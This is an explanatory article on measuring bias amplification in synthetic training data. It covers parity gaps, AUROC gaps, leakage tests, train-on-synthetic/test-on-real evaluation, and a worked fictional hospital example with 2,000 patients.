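# Measuring bias amplification in synthetic training data: parity gap, AUROC gap and leakage tests

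## What is being tested

Synthetic data are records, images or texts that a computer model produces in imitation of real ones. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) limits the term to the output of a model fitted to real data to mimic some part of their distribution, which excludes hand-written simulations. Such a model is called a generator, and people use its output to train other models. If the real data link a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, to an outcome, this process may strengthen the link, which is called bias amplification. Researchers test for it mainly with three measures. The parity gap compares how often two groups get the positive outcome, the AUROC gap compares how well a classifier ranks the cases within each group, and leakage measures how well one can guess the attribute from the outcome.

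For example, a hospital may hold real patient records, each with features (age, blood pressure, test results), a sensitive attribute and a label, which is the recorded outcome. The generator learns from these records and produces new ones that have the same columns, including the label, but describe no actual patient. A second model, the downstream classifier, learns from the synthetic records to predict the label from the features. It then makes predictions about real people, and only this last step can benefit or harm anyone. If the real records link ethnicity to death in hospital, the generator may keep, weaken or strengthen that link, and the classifier may then do any of the three.

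Privacy is the most common reason for using synthetic data in place of real data, according to *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation* (Pilgram and El Emam, 2025). Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* that laws protecting patients restrict access to health records, which hinders both new research and the checking of old results. Researchers may be able to share a synthetic copy when they cannot share the original. Pilgram and El Emam describe researchers who made a synthetic version of 90,514 COVID-19 cases from Ontario and used it to train a classifier that predicts death. Its AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.940, compared with 0.945 for training on the real cases. This loss is small, but it is measured across all patients, so one group could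 account for most of it.

Other users have too little real data, or too little of one kind. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) had 168,694 chest CT slices from 1,718 patients, but very few patients in some combinations of sex and age. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, they generated 40,000 synthetic slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and COVID-19 status, so that a classifier would be shown the rare groups as often as the common ones.

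These purposes conflict. A hospital looking for a stand-in for its records wants the generator to reproduce the links in them, perhaps including some it regrets, whereas someone trying to balance or de-bias a data set wants certain links to change.

### Four places to measure, and the choice of reference

An analyst can measure the link between sensitive attribute and outcome in four places:

1. the real labels;
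2. the synthetic labels;
3. the predictions of a classifier trained on real data;
4. the predictions of a classifier trained on synthetic data.

The classifier trained on real data is not part of the chain. Researchers build it purely for comparison.

A claim that synthetic data reproduces, amplifies or reduces bias is meaningful only if the analyst names a reference for comparison. Suppose an outcome is 10 percentage points more frequent among men than among women in the real labels, and 8 points more frequent in the synthetic labels. A classifier trained on the real data predicts the outcome 15 points more often for men, and one trained on the synthetic data 12 points more often. The second classifier's gap is larger than the gap in the real labels but smaller than the first classifier's, so whether bias has grown depends on which gaps are compared.

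| Comparison | In the example | Share it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic labels with real labels | 8 against 10: reduced | The generator's, in the labels |
| Real-trained classifier with real labels | 15 against 10: amplified | The classifier's |
| Synthetic-trained with real-trained classifier | 12 against 15: reduced | The generator's, in the predictions |
| Synthetic-trained classifier with real labels | 12 against 10: amplified | Both together |

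The overall rise of 2 points combines a rise of 5 from the classifier and a fall of 3 from the generator. Readers who see only the overall figure will think the synthetic data made matters worse, when in this example they helped. The generator has two rows because its effect on the labels may differ from its effect on the predictions, since the classifier also learns from all the other columns, which the generator may have altered.

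Comparing two classifiers isolates the generator's effect only if they differ in nothing but their training data. Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations*, trained two identical models, one on real and one on synthetic data, and scored both on the same real test set. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, follow the same principle and call the model trained on original data their "reference point". But their generator also adds random noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. The difference between their two models therefore combines the effects of imitation and noise. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, can better separate the two because they also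 ran versions of their generators without the noise.

Researchers do not agree on the reference for comparison. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed the leakage test for data sets and models. The paper compares a model's predictions with the data set's labels, so a classifier can "amplify" bias in this sense without a generator. Others report a gap by itself, which amounts to comparing it with zero. Pilgram and El Emam object that zero is often the wrong target. Many diseases are more common in one sex, so an analyst needs some idea of the true disparity before counting a gap in diagnoses as bias.

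Andrey and colleagues similarly object that earlier evaluations judged the fairness of classifiers trained on synthetic data without asking whether the real data would have produced fair ones. For each group, they take the performance of a synthetic-trained classifier on real test data and subtract that of a real-trained one. They find a disparate impact where one group loses more than another. This correctly attributes to the synthetic data only the disparity it adds, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the real data are sound, so a generator that perfectly copied discriminatory records would show no disparate impact.

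"A model trained on real data" can be ambiguous, because it can mean the model as downloaded or the model after further training on human-written text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used professional biographies to measure how unequally a small language model recognised the professions of men and women. The index was 10.3 for the downloaded model and 13.2 after further training on human-written biographies alone, before any training on synthetic text. Using the downloaded model as the baseline would attribute this rise of about 3 points to the synthetic text, although human text caused it.

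### Train on synthetic, test on real

The standard way to test a classifier trained on synthetic data is "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" (TSTR). Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch (2017) introduced it in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, where they sought a way to share intensive-care data without exposing patients. The analyst splits the real data into training and test sets and fits the generator to the training set only. The analyst then trains a classifier on synthetic records from the generator and scores its predictions on the real test set.

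TSTR is usually compared with TRTR, in which the classifier trains on real data and is evaluated on the same test set. According to Pilgram and El Emam, low TSTR performance with high TRTR performance means the generator has failed, while low performance on both means the real data were unsuited to the task. They add that a TSTR score above the TRTR score may indicate that the generator has made the data more varied. The same reasoning applies to gaps between groups, so a gap that appears under TSTR but not under TRTR comes from the synthetic data.

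Hyland and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic. On handwritten digits, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.991 when trained and tested on real data, 0.975 under TSTR and 0.988 under the reverse test. They trust the reverse test less because a generator can end up producing only a few kinds of example, and a classifier trained on real data will still handle those well. This is a serious defect for measuring bias, since the missing kinds may be a minority group.

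Van Breugel and van der Schaar give an example that shows another reason to insist on real test data. Suppose that a sensitive attribute influences a feature, which in turn influences the outcome. A publisher copies the real data but fills in the sensitive attribute at random. The attribute is now unrelated to everything else in the published data, so the data look fair. A classifier trained on them learns to rely on the feature, and its predictions on the published records are also unrelated to the attribute. Among real people, however, the feature still depends on the attribute, so the classifier discriminates indirectly. Neither checking the synthetic labels nor testing on synthetic records would have revealed this.

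TSTR works only if the generator has never had access to the test records. This is easy to get wrong. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) reports experiments with four versions of a synthetic training set for identifying molecules from their mass spectra. Only one version was free of contamination, because its generator had trained on the training molecules alone and had produced no spectra for test molecules.

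Ibrahim and colleagues kept each patient's slices within a single partition. However, they fitted their generator to the partition they call "hold-out", which by their description is also the test set for their main comparisons of classifiers. In one comparison, a classifier trained first on balanced synthetic slices and then on 1% of the real training data scored 0.52 in its worst-served group, compared with 0.17 for a classifier trained on all the real data, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of that advantage may come from synthetic slices modelled on the test patients.

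### Distorted links and missing groups

In *Bt-GAN*, Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues (2024) distinguish two faults in synthetic health records. Correlation bias is a harmful link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome, which the generator may learn from the real data and strengthen. Representation bias occurs when some subgroups are missing from the synthetic data, or make up a smaller or larger share of it than of the real data.

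Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose women make up half of the real patients and a quarter of the synthetic ones, but their death rate is the same in both. The link between sex and death is intact, so comparing death rates will not reveal that women are underrepresented. Conversely, a generator can produce the right number of women but the wrong number of deaths among them. Both faults occur together when the generator produces too few members of a group defined partly by the outcome. If it produces too few women who died, for example, both the number of women and their death rate fall. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues warn that a classifier's predictions can then be severely biased while its overall accuracy remains acceptable.

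Generators tend to treat groups unequally, and Andrey and colleagues give several reasons. A generator may be able to express the pattern in one group but not the more complicated pattern in another. A small group supplies fewer records to learn from, and a more varied group needs more of them. Noise added for privacy tends to affect small groups more, though some generators can show the opposite effect. *Synthetic Health Data* cites findings that common tools, including HealthGAN, produce records whose resemblance to the real ones differs between sociodemographic groups.

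The parity gap and leakage tests address correlation bias. The AUROC gap does so less directly, and it can also reflect representation bias, because a classifier trained on few members of a group will often rank them badly. None of these measures replaces comparing each subgroup's share of the synthetic records with its share of the real ones.

### The word "leakage"

In research on bias, leakage is the accuracy of a classifier, called the attacker, that is trained to infer a sensitive attribute from labels or predictions alone. Data leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it uses the labels in a data set, and model leakage is its accuracy when it uses a model's predictions. For example, if an attacker can infer patients' ethnicity from their predicted outcomes alone, ethnicity and predicted outcomes are linked.

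Most people in machine learning use "data leakage" differently, to mean that test data have contaminated the training data, as in the mass-spectrum case. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* likens it to "teaching to the test". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's page of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Such contamination can spoil a measurement of bias, but an attacker's accuracy does not measure contamination.

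Privacy researchers define leakage differently. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) say synthetic data leak when an outsider can work out whether a particular person's record was used to fit the generator. In their example, an insurer checks an applicant against a hospital's public synthetic cancer data and so learns the diagnosis.

A related breach, attribute disclosure, is closer to leakage as the term is used in work on bias, because it also involves predicting a sensitive fact about a person. But Pilgram and El Emam count such a prediction as a breach only if the people in the original data are more exposed than outsiders. They treat a prediction that works equally well for everyone as general knowledge. Leakage in the bias sense is general knowledge of this kind, and analysts measure it on people who were not in the attacker's training data. A synthetic data set may therefore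 protect every patient in the original data and still have a high leakage score.

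## A worked example with 2,000 patients

The hospital in this example is fictional, and its figures are round so that readers can check them by hand. It has 2,000 real patients whose data was not used in any training, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Patients readmitted within a year are positive cases, and the rest are negative cases.

One classifier was trained on real records from other patients at the same hospital. A generator trained on the same records produced 2,000 synthetic patients, again 1,000 in each group, and a second classifier was trained on those. Both classifiers then predicted readmission for the 2,000 real patients.

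| | Positives in group A | Positives in group B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 0.10 |
| Predictions of the real-trained classifier | 320 (32%) | 180 (18%) | 0.14 |
| Synthetic labels | 350 (35%) | 150 (15%) | 0.20 |
| Predictions of the synthetic-trained classifier | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) | 0.30 |

### The parity gap

The parity gap is the share of positives in one group minus the share in the other. Among predictions, the positives include true positives (TP), patients who did come back, and false positives (FP), patients who did not. With N for the number of patients in a group, 1 for group A and 2 for group B, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues write the gap as

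(TP₁ + FP₁)/N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂)/N₂

For the synthetic-trained classifier, the parity gap is 400/1,000 − 100/1,000 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. TP + FP counts everyone the classifier flagged, so an analyst can compute the gap without knowing which patients came back. For the same reason, the gap does not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

A positive gap here means that group A has more positives. Some researchers drop the sign. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that read retinal images, reports the larger rate minus the smaller. With that method, a gap of +0.10 in the labels and −0.10 in the predictions would both be reported as 0.10, and a complete reversal of the link would look like perfect copying.

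A perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 0.10 at this hospital, so the target is not zero. Each mistake changes one group's rate by only 0.001, so a classifier would have to make at least 100 mistakes among the 2,000 patients to reduce the gap to zero.

### Which errors widen the gap

The synthetic-trained classifier's gap is 0.20 larger than the gap in the real labels, and its errors account for all of that. Suppose it makes the fewest errors that its rates allow:

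| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 100 |
| False positives | 100 | 0 |
| False negatives (FN): came back, not flagged | 0 | 100 |
| True negatives: did not come back, not flagged | 600 | 800 |

That makes 200 errors in 2,000 predictions, or 10%. In each group the classifier flags TP + FP patients, while TP + FN patients really came back. Subtracting one from the other removes the true positives and leaves FP − FN. Hence, for any classifier,

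predicted gap − label gap = (FP₁ − FN₁)/N₁ − (FP₂ − FN₂)/N₂

Here the right-hand side is 100/1,000 − (−100/1,000) = 0.20, which matches 0.30 − 0.10.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *BRIDGE the Gap* to study software that grades school science answers, comparing pupils still learning English with everyone else. They rearrange it into two parts, the extra false positives in the favoured group and the extra false negatives in the other. At the hospital each part contributes 0.10. They suggest that the gap arises because training minimises the average error over all examples, and high-scoring answers by English learners were less than 1% of their data, so mistakes on those answers barely affected that average. The decomposition is arithmetic and holds whatever the cause, so finding this pattern elsewhere would not by itself confirm their explanation.

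The identity requires labels and predictions for the same people. It cannot break down the difference between the gap in the synthetic labels (0.20) and the gap in the predictions for real patients (0.30), because the real patients have no synthetic labels. It does apply to the real-trained classifier, whose extra 0.04 means a net 20 too many patients predicted positive in group A and 20 too few in group B.

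A classifier can also be wrong about many people and leave the gap alone, if its false positives and false negatives cancel within each group. Conversely, a gap that grows reveals something about the errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it flags. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a proof that if both rates are the same in both groups, then

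predicted gap = label gap × (TPR − FPR)

ignoring signs. The factor TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, so a classifier with equal error rates can never have a larger gap than the labels. Both classifiers at the hospital do, and one can therefore conclude from the parity gaps alone that each of them errs at different rates in the two groups.

A smaller gap is much weaker evidence. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would have a gap of 0.07 instead of the labels' 0.10, through ordinary mistakes and without any attempt at fairness. The same proof shows that when a quarter of all patients are positive, as here, a classifier with equal error rates and half the labels' gap must misclassify at least 12.5% of patients.

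### Gaps that depend on the true outcome

The equal-opportunity gap is the true-positive rate in one group minus that in the other. The classifier flags all 300 patients in group A who came back, but only 100 of the 200 in group B, so the gap is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If the hospital offers extra care to the patients the classifier flags, half the patients in group B who need it won't get it.

Some researchers also compare false-positive rates, which are 14% in group A and zero in group B, and report an "equalized odds" gap. *FOCUS* takes the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, which here gives 0.50. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two differences, which gives 0.64.

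AUROC is calculated from the classifier's scores before a threshold turns them into yes-or-no answers. Group A has 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one patient who came back and one who did not. The group's AUROC is the share of these pairs that the scores rank correctly, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC gap is group A's AUROC minus group B's, which is calculated from 160,000 pairs. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues define the gap as an absolute value but report some negative gaps, so readers of such results should check which convention applies.

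Suppose the synthetic-trained classifier gives these scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 at 0.9 | 100 at 0.7, 600 at 0.2 |
| Group B | 100 at 0.6, 100 at 0.4 | 800 at 0.2 |

Applying a threshold of 0.5 to these scores reproduces the earlier table of errors exactly. But within each group, every patient who came back has a higher score than every patient who did not, so the AUROC is 1 in both groups and the AUROC gap is zero. The parity gap is still 0.30 and the equal-opportunity gap 0.50. Real classifiers don't rank patients perfectly, but they can show the same pattern. If all the scores in one group fall by the same amount, the group's AUROC stays the same because the order doesn't change, but fewer of its members pass the threshold.

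Something similar happens with real patients. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) examines models that predicted which people taking medication for opioid use disorder would stay in treatment. The models' AUROCs were broadly similar across race, ethnicity and age, but true-positive and false-positive rates differed at the chosen threshold. The researchers had to adjust the thresholds to reduce these differences.

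Comparing AUROCs within groups also leaves out every pair with one patient from each group. In the table of scores, every patient in group A who came back outranks every patient in group B who did not. But the patients in group B who came back outrank only 600 of the 700 patients in group A who did not, or 86%. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes measuring this difference.

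Kallus and Zhou tried it on records from COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, had accused COMPAS of bias because its error rates differed by race, and the company behind it replied that AUROCs within each race were about equal. Kallus and Zhou fitted their own risk score to the data. Its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70), but comparisons across races favoured white defendants. When the score compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who reoffended violently, it ranked the Black defendant as safer 60% of the time. When it compared a white defendant who did not reoffend with a Black defendant who reoffended violently, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

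The parity gap can also be zero when AUROC differs between groups. Suppose a different classifier gives every patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 243 of the 300 who came back get 0.8, and so do 7 of the other 700. In group B, 50 of the 200 who came back and 200 of the other 800 get 0.8. The classifier flags the patients who score 0.8, which is 250 in each group, so the parity gap is zero. With only two possible scores, the AUROC equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. That is (1 + 0.81 − 0.01)/2 = 0.90 in group A and (1 + 0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0.50 in group B, which is no better than picking patients at random.

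### Guessing the group from one answer

The leakage test that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 works in the opposite direction. An attacker guesses a patient's group from that patient's label or prediction. In this example, the attacker gets equal numbers of patients from each group.

When the attacker sees a single yes or no, only four rules are possible. Two of them ignore the answer, always naming A or always naming B, and are right half the time. A third names A for a yes and B for a no. If the positive rates are p₁ and p₂, this rule is right for a share p₁ of group A and a share 1 − p₂ of group B, an average of

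(p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2 = (1 + parity gap)/2

The fourth rule does the reverse and is better when the gap is negative. The best attacker's accuracy is therefore (1 + |parity gap|)/2. For the synthetic-trained classifier, the attacker correctly guesses the group of the 400 flagged patients in A and the 900 unflagged patients in B, or 1,300 of 2,000 (65%).

| | Parity gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.10 | 55% |
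| Predictions of the real-trained classifier | 0.14 | 57% |
| Synthetic labels | 0.20 | 60% |
| Predictions of the synthetic-trained classifier | 0.30 | 65% |

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) prove this formula for this set of four rules in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. Leakage rises half as much as the parity gap, so a rise of 0.20 in the gap adds 10 percentage points to the attacker's score. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, leakage, like an unsigned gap, doesn't show the gap's direction. If a generator reversed the link between group and readmission but kept the gap the same size, the attacker's score would stay at 55%.

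The connection predates the current use of the term "leakage". In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) started from the "80 percent rule" in American employment law, under which a selection process is suspect if the disadvantaged group's success rate is at most 80% of the other group's. They showed that if a process fails this test, its decisions can be used to predict a person's group better than chance. They measured prediction by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, this equals (1 + π₀ − π₁)/2, where π₀ is the disadvantaged group's success rate and π₁ is the other group's. With success rates of 10% and 40%, the error is 35%, equivalent to an accuracy of 65%.

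The law, however, uses the ratio of the two groups' rates, while leakage depends on the difference between them. When outcomes are rare, the ratio can be far from 1 even though the difference is small. If 2% of one group and 1% of the other die, the ratio is 0.5, but the parity gap is 0.01 and the best attacker scores 50.5%. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes uninformative as the disadvantaged group's rate approaches zero. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily bad while the attacker's score stays arbitrarily close to 50%. An analyst who studies a rare outcome such as death should therefore report the ratio alongside the gap.

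Feldman and colleagues wanted to guess the group from people's features, before any decision existed. If nobody can do this, no classifier that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently. Madras and colleagues prove a version of this for features that a neural network has computed from the original data. If a classifier has a parity gap of 0.30, an attacker with the same features can run it and use its answers to guess the group, scoring 65%. The best possible attacker therefore scores at least 65%. It follows that if the best possible attacker scores only 60%, no classifier that uses those features can have a gap above 0.20.

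With many features, nobody can try every rule, so the analyst trains an attacker and hopes that it comes close to the best one. Wang and colleagues therefore describe measured leakage as a lower bound on the true figure. A high score shows that the link exists, but a low score may only mean that the attacker was poor, so a ceiling calculated from it is unreliable.

### What the attacker adds

Training an attacker is useful when the output holds more than a single yes or no, because leakage can then capture more than the parity gap.

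Scores are the most common case. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to 250 patients in each group, 0.4 to the other 750 in group A, and 0.1 to the other 750 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the parity gap is zero, and an attacker that sees only the decisions guesses the patient's group correctly half the time. An attacker that sees the scores can identify the group of every patient at 0.4 or 0.1 and has to guess only for the 500 at 0.8, so it is right 87.5% of the time. The difference in scores is harmless only as long as the threshold stays at 0.5. At 0.3, the classifier would flag everyone in group A and a quarter of group B.

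*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that thresholds change in practice, for instance when a college has more places one year than the next. Its example has four people, with scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in the first group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the parity gap is zero. At 0.6, the paper reports a gap of 0.67, but its own formula gives 0.5, because one of the two people in the second group passes and nobody in the first does.

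A popular alternative avoids thresholds by subtracting the groups' average scores. Han and colleagues show that this can fail too. In their example, one group has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9, and the other has six people at 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero, even though a person's score reveals their group. They propose measuring the area between the two groups' score distributions. This measure is closely related to leakage, because half the area between the density curves equals the share by which the best attacker improves on a coin toss, just as the parity gap does for a single decision.

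Aalmoes and colleagues compared leakage from a classifier's decisions and its scores on real data. Their classifier used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. An attacker given only the decisions inferred sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in the two groups) of 0.58, and one given the scores reached 0.68. For race the figures were 0.56 and 0.61. On COMPAS records, the scores gave the attacker no advantage, so the benefit of scores varies between data sets. If an analyst gives one attacker yes-or-no labels and another the classifier's scores, leakage may appear to be amplified merely because scores are more detailed.

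The other case is several labels at once. Suppose the hospital also records long stays, and that in each group half the patients stayed long and half came back. The parity gap is zero for both labels. The combinations differ:

| | Both | Neither | Long stay only | Readmission only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

The attacker does no better than chance with either label alone, but given both, it guesses A when they agree and B when they differ, and is right 80% of the time. An analyst could also have found this with a parity gap by treating "has both labels" as a separate outcome, with rates of 40% in A and 10% in B. But ten labels have 45 pairs, and the attacker searches all combinations without anyone listing them.

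In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) built such a case with images of handwritten digits. They assigned half the digits to each of two arbitrary groups and used white pixels in three corners as labels. Each label was balanced between the groups, but 80% of the images with one pair of labels belonged to the same group. That share rose to 92% in the trained model's predictions, and for another pair it rose from 80% to 99%. The amplification measures that use one label at a time were all 0.0.

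Averages can also hide amplification. In another of their experiments, bias rose by 0.61 for one label and fell by 0.60 for another, so the average change was about zero. A hospital that averaged signed parity gaps over several outcomes would have the same problem.

### Correcting for ordinary mistakes

A classifier that makes random errors weakens the link between group and outcome in its predictions. If we compare those predictions directly with the true labels, the classifier will seem to have reduced bias when it has only added errors. Accuracy matching corrects for this by adding random errors to the labels until they are as inaccurate as the classifier.

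If we flip each label with probability e, a group with positive rate p has an expected new rate of p(1 − e) from positives that stay positive plus (1 − p)e from negatives that become positive, which simplifies to e + p(1 − 2e). The constant e cancels when we subtract one group's rate from the other's, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. This is the formula for equal error rates again, with TPR = 1 − e and FPR = e.

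The synthetic-trained classifier is wrong for 10% of patients. Flipping 10% of the real labels to match that error rate changes the positive rates from 30% and 20% to 34% and 26%. The parity gap falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and leakage falls from 55% to 54%. Amplification measured against the flipped labels is 65 − 54 = 11 points, up from 10 with the original labels.

The correction matters more for the classifier with equal rates of 80% and 10%. Its gap of 0.07 gives a leakage of 53.5%, which is 1.5 points below the real labels and looks like a reduction in bias. But the classifier mislabels 12.5% of patients, and real labels with that many random errors have a leakage of 53.75%. After matching for errors, the reduction is only 0.25 points.

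The result depends on the measure of accuracy to match and the number of rounds of flipping. Wang and colleagues match F1, which combines the share of real positives that a classifier finds with the share of its predicted positives that are real. Doing so at the hospital would mean flipping 11% of the labels and would change the answer by a tenth of a point. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, warn that the bias in the flipped labels can vary considerably between rounds, and they report confidence intervals over many rounds. With 1,000 patients in each group, the leakage from a single round at 10% has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is not much less than the one-point correction.

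Tokas and colleagues also object to subtracting leakages, because subtraction treats a rise from no bias to 0.05 the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. The first seems more worrying to them. Their own measure divides the difference by the sum of the two leakages.

### Groups of unequal size

All the leakage figures so far assume equal groups. Suppose the hospital instead has 1,600 patients in group A and 400 in group B, with the same rates as before. An attacker that always guesses A is now right 80% of the time without using any input.

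No rule that guesses a patient's group from a single yes or no does better here than always guessing A. Even among the patients the synthetic-trained classifier leaves unflagged, 960 belong to group A and 360 to group B. Raw accuracy is therefore 80% for the real labels, the synthetic labels and both sets of predictions. This figure is inflated, and it hides the effect entirely, because the difference between any two of these accuracies is zero while the parity gap triples.

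One remedy, used by Wang and colleagues, is to train and test the attackers on equal numbers of men and women. Another, used by Aalmoes and colleagues, is to keep everyone and use balanced accuracy, which restores the values of 55%, 57%, 60% and 65%.

An attacker trained on unequal groups can miss leakage even when it is scored properly. In the census data of Aalmoes and colleagues, 90% of people were white and 68% were men. A neural network trained in the usual way to infer race or sex from the classifier's decisions had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 for both, no better than chance, which suggests that it had learned to predict the majority group. Trying the four possible rules and keeping the best gave the 0.56 and 0.58 reported above.

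### Sampling error in a small group

Small groups also make every measured gap uncertain, some much more than others. Suppose the outcome is now death in hospital, and the test data contain a minority group of 400 patients with 30 deaths and a majority group of 1,600 with 120 deaths. Suppose also that in both groups the classifier predicts death for 7.5% of patients, finds half the deaths and has an AUROC of 0.80. All the true gaps are then zero, but the gaps measured in any one sample will rarely be exactly zero. The table gives the range that would contain about 95% of the measured values, according to standard approximations.

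| Measure | What it rests on in the minority | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 400 patients | ±0.03 |
| Leakage of one yes-or-no prediction, 400 patients per group | 400 patients | 50% ± 2 points |
| AUROC gap | 30 deaths, each paired with 370 survivors | ±0.11 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 30 deaths | ±0.20 |

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, explains the last row. The true-positive rate depends only on positive cases, so the effective sample size is the number of positives in the smaller group. With 30 deaths in the minority group, one more missed death lowers the minority's true-positive rate by 3.3 percentage points. In such data, an AUROC gap of 0.08 or an equal-opportunity gap of 0.15 may be due to chance alone, but a parity gap of 0.08 almost certainly is not.

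The figure for leakage is optimistic, because an analyst who trains an attacker must hold back some patients to test it on. If the analyst tests on only a fifth of the patients, 80 per group, the range widens to ±4 points. The range can then extend below 50%, although the formula gives the best attacker at least 50%. A score below 50% on held-out patients is a sign of chance or a failed attacker, and does not mean that the classifier is fairer than a coin toss.

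Measuring the parity gaps of the real labels and the predictions on the same patients reduces the uncertainty in their difference. In the readmission example, the rise of 0.20 would have a margin of about ±0.05 if the sampling errors of the two gaps were independent. The actual margin is about half that, because most patients have the same label and prediction, so their contributions cancel. Only the 10% whom the classifier gets wrong add uncertainty. The same applies when a real-trained and a synthetic-trained classifier score the same test patients.

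Generating more synthetic patients does not solve the problem. With 100,000 of them, a hospital can measure the gap in the synthetic labels with almost no sampling error. But if the generator learned from 30 real deaths in the minority, it has reproduced the chance features of those 30, and a different 30 might have led to a different gap. The ranges in the table also leave out the variation between training runs of the generator. To estimate that, the analyst has to train the generator several times and repeat the whole measurement for each run.

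## Photographs: how leakage is measured and how it can mislead

Researchers developed the leakage test on photographs to find out whether image classifiers exaggerate the gender stereotypes in their training data. The experiments in this section train classifiers on real images with real labels and involve no generator, so any amplification they find comes from the classifier. An analyst of synthetic data has to separate this amplification from the generator's.

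Studies of leakage in photographs repeatedly use two image collections, COCO and imSitu. COCO contains everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, and imSitu's images are each labelled with an activity, such as cooking or driving. Researchers took people's gender from written captions in COCO and from a label for the person performing the activity in imSitu.

### Counting how often labels occur together

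In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the content of an image and the gender of the person in it. Women were 67% of the cooks in imSitu's training images and 84% in the model's predictions for new images, an amplification of 0.17.

The figure for a whole data set is the average, over activities, of how much the majority gender's share grows from the training images to the predictions. It was 0.050 for imSitu's 212 activities and 0.072 for those in which one gender had more than 70% of the training images, so bias grew most in the activities that were already most skewed. For 66 objects in COCO, the average on the test images was 0.040.

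In the hospital example, the equivalent measure is group A's share of the readmitted patients. This share is 300 of 500 (60%) in the real labels and 400 of 500 (80%) in the predictions of the classifier trained on synthetic data, so the amplification is 0.20. The parity gap rises by the same amount, but only because the groups are the same size and a quarter of the patients are positive in both the real labels and the predictions.

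*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that when one group is much larger than the other, a share above one half no longer indicates a link. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men are 56% of the people in images with ovens, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as linked to men. But men are about 71% of the people in the whole dataset, so ovens are linked to women. The trained model strengthened that link by lowering men's share of the oven images by 10 points, which the measure recorded as a reduction in bias.

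The measure is also sensitive to the threshold for predicting gender. The COCO model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, although only 71.2% contained one. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that these shares matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The method Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

### Separating two directions

A model that predicts both gender and objects can exaggerate the link between them in two ways. A woman in the image may make it more likely to predict an oven, or an oven may make it more likely to predict a woman. The 2017 measure uses only the predictions, so it can't separate the two effects. In COCO, men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. But the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of images of men, against 0.32% in the labels. The exaggeration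 came from its gender predictions, since it predicted a man in 78% of the images that contained a keyboard, against 70% in the labels.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore calculate two figures, which hold a different variable fixed at its true value:

- attribute to outcome: P(predicted outcome | true group) − P(true outcome | true group)
- outcome to attribute: P(predicted group | true outcome) − P(true group | true outcome)

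They do this for every pair of a group and an outcome. If the two occur together more often in the training data than by chance, an increase counts as amplification; otherwise, a decrease does. They then average over all pairs.

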